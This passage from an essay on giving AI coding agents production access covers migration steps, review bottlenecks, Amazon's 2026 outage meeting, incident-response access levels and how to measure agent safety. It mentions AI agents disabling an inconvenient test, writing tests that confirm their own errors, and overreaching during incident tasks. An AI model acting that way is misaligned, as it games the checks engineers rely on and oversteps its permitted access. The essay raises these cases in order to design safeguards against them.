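| 3 | Copies the existing prices into `price_cents` in small batches | Empty the column and copy again |
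| 4 | Switches reads to `price_cents`, for a few customers first, and keeps writing both columns | Switch reads back to `price` |
| 5 | Stops writing `price` after a month | Refill `price` from `price_cents` |
| 6 | Backs up `price` and deletes it | Restore the backup |

Step 2 has to come before step 3 because copying takes time. If the shop has 40 million orders and copies 10,000 every five seconds, copying them all takes about five and a half hours. Customers place nearly 17,000 orders in that time, and the old program would leave `price_cents` empty for all of them.

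Before step 4, somebody has to check the copy. The script multiplies newer prices by 100 and leaves older ones unchanged, so a wrong cut-off date would make some prices a hundred times too high or too low. A check for empty rows would miss this error because no price would be missing, but comparing the totals with the payment company's records would reveal it.

The month before step 5 gives the accountants time to close their books with the new column. Before step 6, the team can also block all programs from reading `price` for a few days. If the warehouse's program still reads that column, it will fail while the data still exists, and the team can get it working again by changing one setting.

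An agent can write each step as a separate pull request and test it on synthetic data. The engineer should decide when each step runs, because the timing depends on things outside the code, such as whether the accountants have finished.

### When agents write more than people can review

These gates work only if people have time for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers hadn't become faster, so the company kept pace by letting more work skip human review.

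If output really doubled, people there reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number they left unreviewed grew almost sixfold. Out of every 100 pull requests, they used to review 89 and leave 11 unreviewed. The same developers would now produce 200, of which people would review 136 and leave 64 unreviewed.

This doesn't show how many faults got through. A company can sensibly skip human review for a corrected spelling mistake. But the AI-written pull requests were larger than the others (a median of 66 changed lines, against 41) and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. At the company with the doubling target, reviewers wrote more comments but needed no more rounds. In both cases, reviewers spend more effort on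 each AI-written change, and they also have more of these changes to review.

Some companies have given up human review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This could work if the remaining gates are good enough without a reviewer, but there are signs that at many companies they aren't. In *DORA 2025*, a summary of long-running research on software teams, Harvey (2025) reports that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

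Automated tests are a weaker replacement for review if the same agent writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the engineer asks for 10% off orders above $50 and means the price of the goods alone. The agent includes the delivery charge and writes a test that checks for the resulting totals, so the test passes. A second model given the same request may well make the same mistake. The engineer can prevent this by writing four or five sample orders with their correct totals before the agent starts. The shop should also require a person's approval for any change to an existing test, since the agent has already turned off an inconvenient one.

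If a merge deploys automatically, a hurried approval is also the last human decision before customers get the change. The canary can compensate for hurried approvals only while there are few enough merges to test each one on its own. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because the results of overlapping canaries are hard to separate. At 40 minutes each, the web shop can run at most 36 a day. If its agents produce 60 merges a day, the shop has to bundle them, and a bundle is harder to diagnose and roll back than a single small change.

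The shop can get some of that time back by sorting changes by what they could damage. A new button colour could go out after tests and an AI review, while anything that affects payments, access rights or stored data would wait for a person to review it. The sorting should follow fixed rules based on which files a change touches, because an agent that misjudges the risk of its own change would also choose the wrong level of review.

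### Amazon's meeting in March 2026

Amazon faced a similar question in public after its shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. In one of them, customers couldn't pay or see prices for nearly six hours. Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at a weekly meeting on 10 March.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

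In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the document and that somebody had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most important parts of the site.

Amazon rejects this account. It calls the meeting routine and the incidents unrelated to one another. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

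At least one of the two accounts of the approval rule is incomplete. Treadwell may have announced a rule that Amazon never introduced, or the rule Amazon introduced may have been broader. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If these requirements apply to every engineer, Amazon could have tightened its approvals and still truthfully denied having a special rule for engineers who use AI.

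The broader rule, a second review of every change to a critical system, would also be better because it might have caught the wiki incident. A check only on AI-written code would have missed it if, as Amazon says, no such code was involved.

Both rules add to the work of people who already have too much to review. Some engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Engineers whose managers count reviews also have a reason to approve quickly. In an October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) called counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed and warned against using them as targets, but also said they still correlate well with results.

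Amazon could probably settle the argument about AI and outages by using its own records to compare the incident rates of changes made with and without AI, for systems of similar importance. In February, a spokesperson said Amazon had "not seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", as quoted in The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. That statement was about misconfigured access controls and included no figures.

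### Incidents, when waiting also does harm

Release gates take time, which can prolong an outage for customers. Suppose the web shop's payment page fails at three in the morning. The shop loses 1,500 orders if an engineer needs half an hour to wake up, log in and find the cause, but would lose 250 if an agent turned off the faulty feature after five minutes.

The agent also can't do this work in a separate environment. The fault may depend on live traffic or on one unusual order, so it might not appear in a copy of the system.

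This is a good argument for giving agents some access to production. It's less clear how much, because Ji and colleagues saw agents overreach most in groups of tasks that include typical steps in an incident, such as rolling back a service's configuration and removing a faulty server from traffic. The Kiro outage also began with a repair, if the newspaper's sources are right.

AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists emergency workflows that skip the automated steps as a common mistake. This is sound advice for new code, which is at least as likely to be wrong when someone writes it in a hurry. It applies less to a rollback, because the earlier version has already passed those steps and served customers. An agent that can only roll back is therefore much safer than one that can deploy its own fix.

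### Four levels of access

A company can choose between several levels of access for an agent that helps with incidents:

| Level | What the agent can do on the live shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read logs, measurements and a copy of the database | It leaks data, slows the service down or gives bad advice |
| Proposals | Prepare a change that a person approves | A tired person approves it without understanding it |
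| Fixed list | Turn off a listed feature, return to the last version, add up to three servers | It picks the wrong action, or the right one at a bad time |
| Open-ended | Run any command that its credential permits | Anything the credential covers |

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that uses the first two levels and is the first to respond when the systems that build and test Anthropic's code fail. Other teams depend on these systems all day, so they count as production.

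The agent has its own account and reads alerts, logs and measurements. An engineer can give it rules such as "wake me if the error rate stays above 2% for five minutes and nobody is deploying". When an incident opens, the agent starts several subagents to investigate different possible causes at once. It posts its first analysis after a median of 14 minutes, and in the fastest cases it has identified the cause within four minutes.

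At ten one evening, about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. The agent found that they had stopped when someone turned on a feature flag that morning, and reported that turning the flag off would be safe. A person turned it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

Anthropic calls the starter kit it publishes for other companies read-only, but its own team lets agents do more. One agent's most common fix is a pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent gradually turns feature flags up or down and watches for problems. This resembles the third level, except that the second agent runs with the engineer's own permissions. If that account can do more than change flags, so can the agent, and only its instructions limit it to changing flags.

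The published results are mostly about speed. Anthropic admits that the agent isn't always right the first time but doesn't say how often it is wrong. Anthropic also sells the product the agent runs on. Its account is decent evidence that agents are useful for diagnosis, but it provides little evidence about how safely they would act alone.

Read-only access also has risks. Logs often contain email addresses, and sometimes passwords logged by mistake. Another of Anthropic's agents summarises incidents in a channel that anyone in the company can read, so a careless summary could expose these details to the whole company. Several subagents searching the same database at once may also add load to a service that is already having problems. The web shop could remove personal details from the logs, give the agent a copy of the database to query, and have the database cancel any query that runs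 longer than ten seconds.

Bad advice is harder to prevent. In Amazon's wiki incident, the AI tool didn't need permission to change anything, because an engineer made the change on its advice. Anthropic's agent keeps a file of lessons from past incidents and reads it before each investigation, but the file could go out of date, as Amazon's wiki did. One lesson in it, from a mistake by the engineer, is to query the data before theorising, which is a useful precaution for the agent too.

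### When direct action is defensible

Letting an agent act on production without prior approval is defensible under five conditions. Turning off the shop's new payment page through a feature flag called `new-checkout` illustrates them.

1. The target has a name. The agent may change `new-checkout` on the live shop and nothing else. "Fix the payment problem" would leave it to guess.
2. The credential is narrow and expires soon. A broker issues a key that can change only this flag and stops working after 15 minutes. If the agent saves the key in a file, the next agent that finds it can't use it.
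3. The team has tested the way back. Somebody has turned the flag off and on again in production on a quiet afternoon and knows that it takes ten seconds.
4. Any deletion is a soft delete, which the team can still undo for a while, as in Railway's 48-hour window. The flag deletes nothing, but clearing a full disk would.
5. A person is on call. She gets a message when the agent acts and can reverse the action, although she doesn't have to approve it first.

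The shop should also limit the number of attempts. If turning off the flag doesn't help, the agent's diagnosis was probably wrong, and the agent should wake the engineer instead of trying another fix.

A fixed list needs regular checks, because an action can stop being reversible without anyone changing the list. Suppose the old payment page still reads the `price` column. Turning off `new-checkout` is safe through step 4 of the migration, but after step 5 recent orders have no value in that column, so turning it off would break the payment page for customers. Whoever carries out step 5 has to remove the action from the list first.

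Actions that nobody can reverse, such as a refund or an email to every customer, don't belong on any such list. A short-lived key doesn't make them reversible, so they should wait for a person even during an outage. Open-ended write access fails the first two conditions by definition. It's hard to defend for anything customers depend on, except perhaps when the service is already completely down, nobody is reachable, and the agent can't touch the backups.

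### Whether agents could become the safer operators

Some engineers reasonably expect agents to become safer than people at this work, at least at night. An agent can read a thousand lines of logs in seconds and doesn't get tired, and the classifier in Anthropic's tester study kept its detection rate while people's fell. A tired engineer can run a command on the wrong server, as happened at GitLab. If agents become safer, requiring a person's approval would cause outages instead of preventing them.

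How fast an agent resolves incidents doesn't show whether it handles them as safely as engineers do. A company would have to compare how often the agent and the engineers made an incident worse, on similar incidents and with the same permissions. Its existing records wouldn't be enough, because it would probably have given the agent the easy incidents. The fairest method is to assign incidents at random within the types that both can handle, and have someone who doesn't know who acted judge the outcome.

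Showing that an agent does less harm than engineers takes many incidents, because harm is rare. Suppose engineers make things worse in one incident out of 200 (0.5%). To be 95% confident that the agent's rate is lower, a company would need about 600 incidents in a row without the agent causing harm (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). With two incidents a week, the web shop would need almost six years, and by then it would have replaced the model several times. Only large companies, or many small ones that share their records, could collect enough cases in time.

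A lower-risk way to begin is for the agent to spend a few months writing down what it would do in each incident while the engineer does the actual work. She can then count the proposals that would have hit the wrong target, and the nights when the agent proposed the right action 20 minutes before she found it. This can't show how the agent would react after its own action had gone wrong, so the team would need to rehearse that on a system it can safely break.
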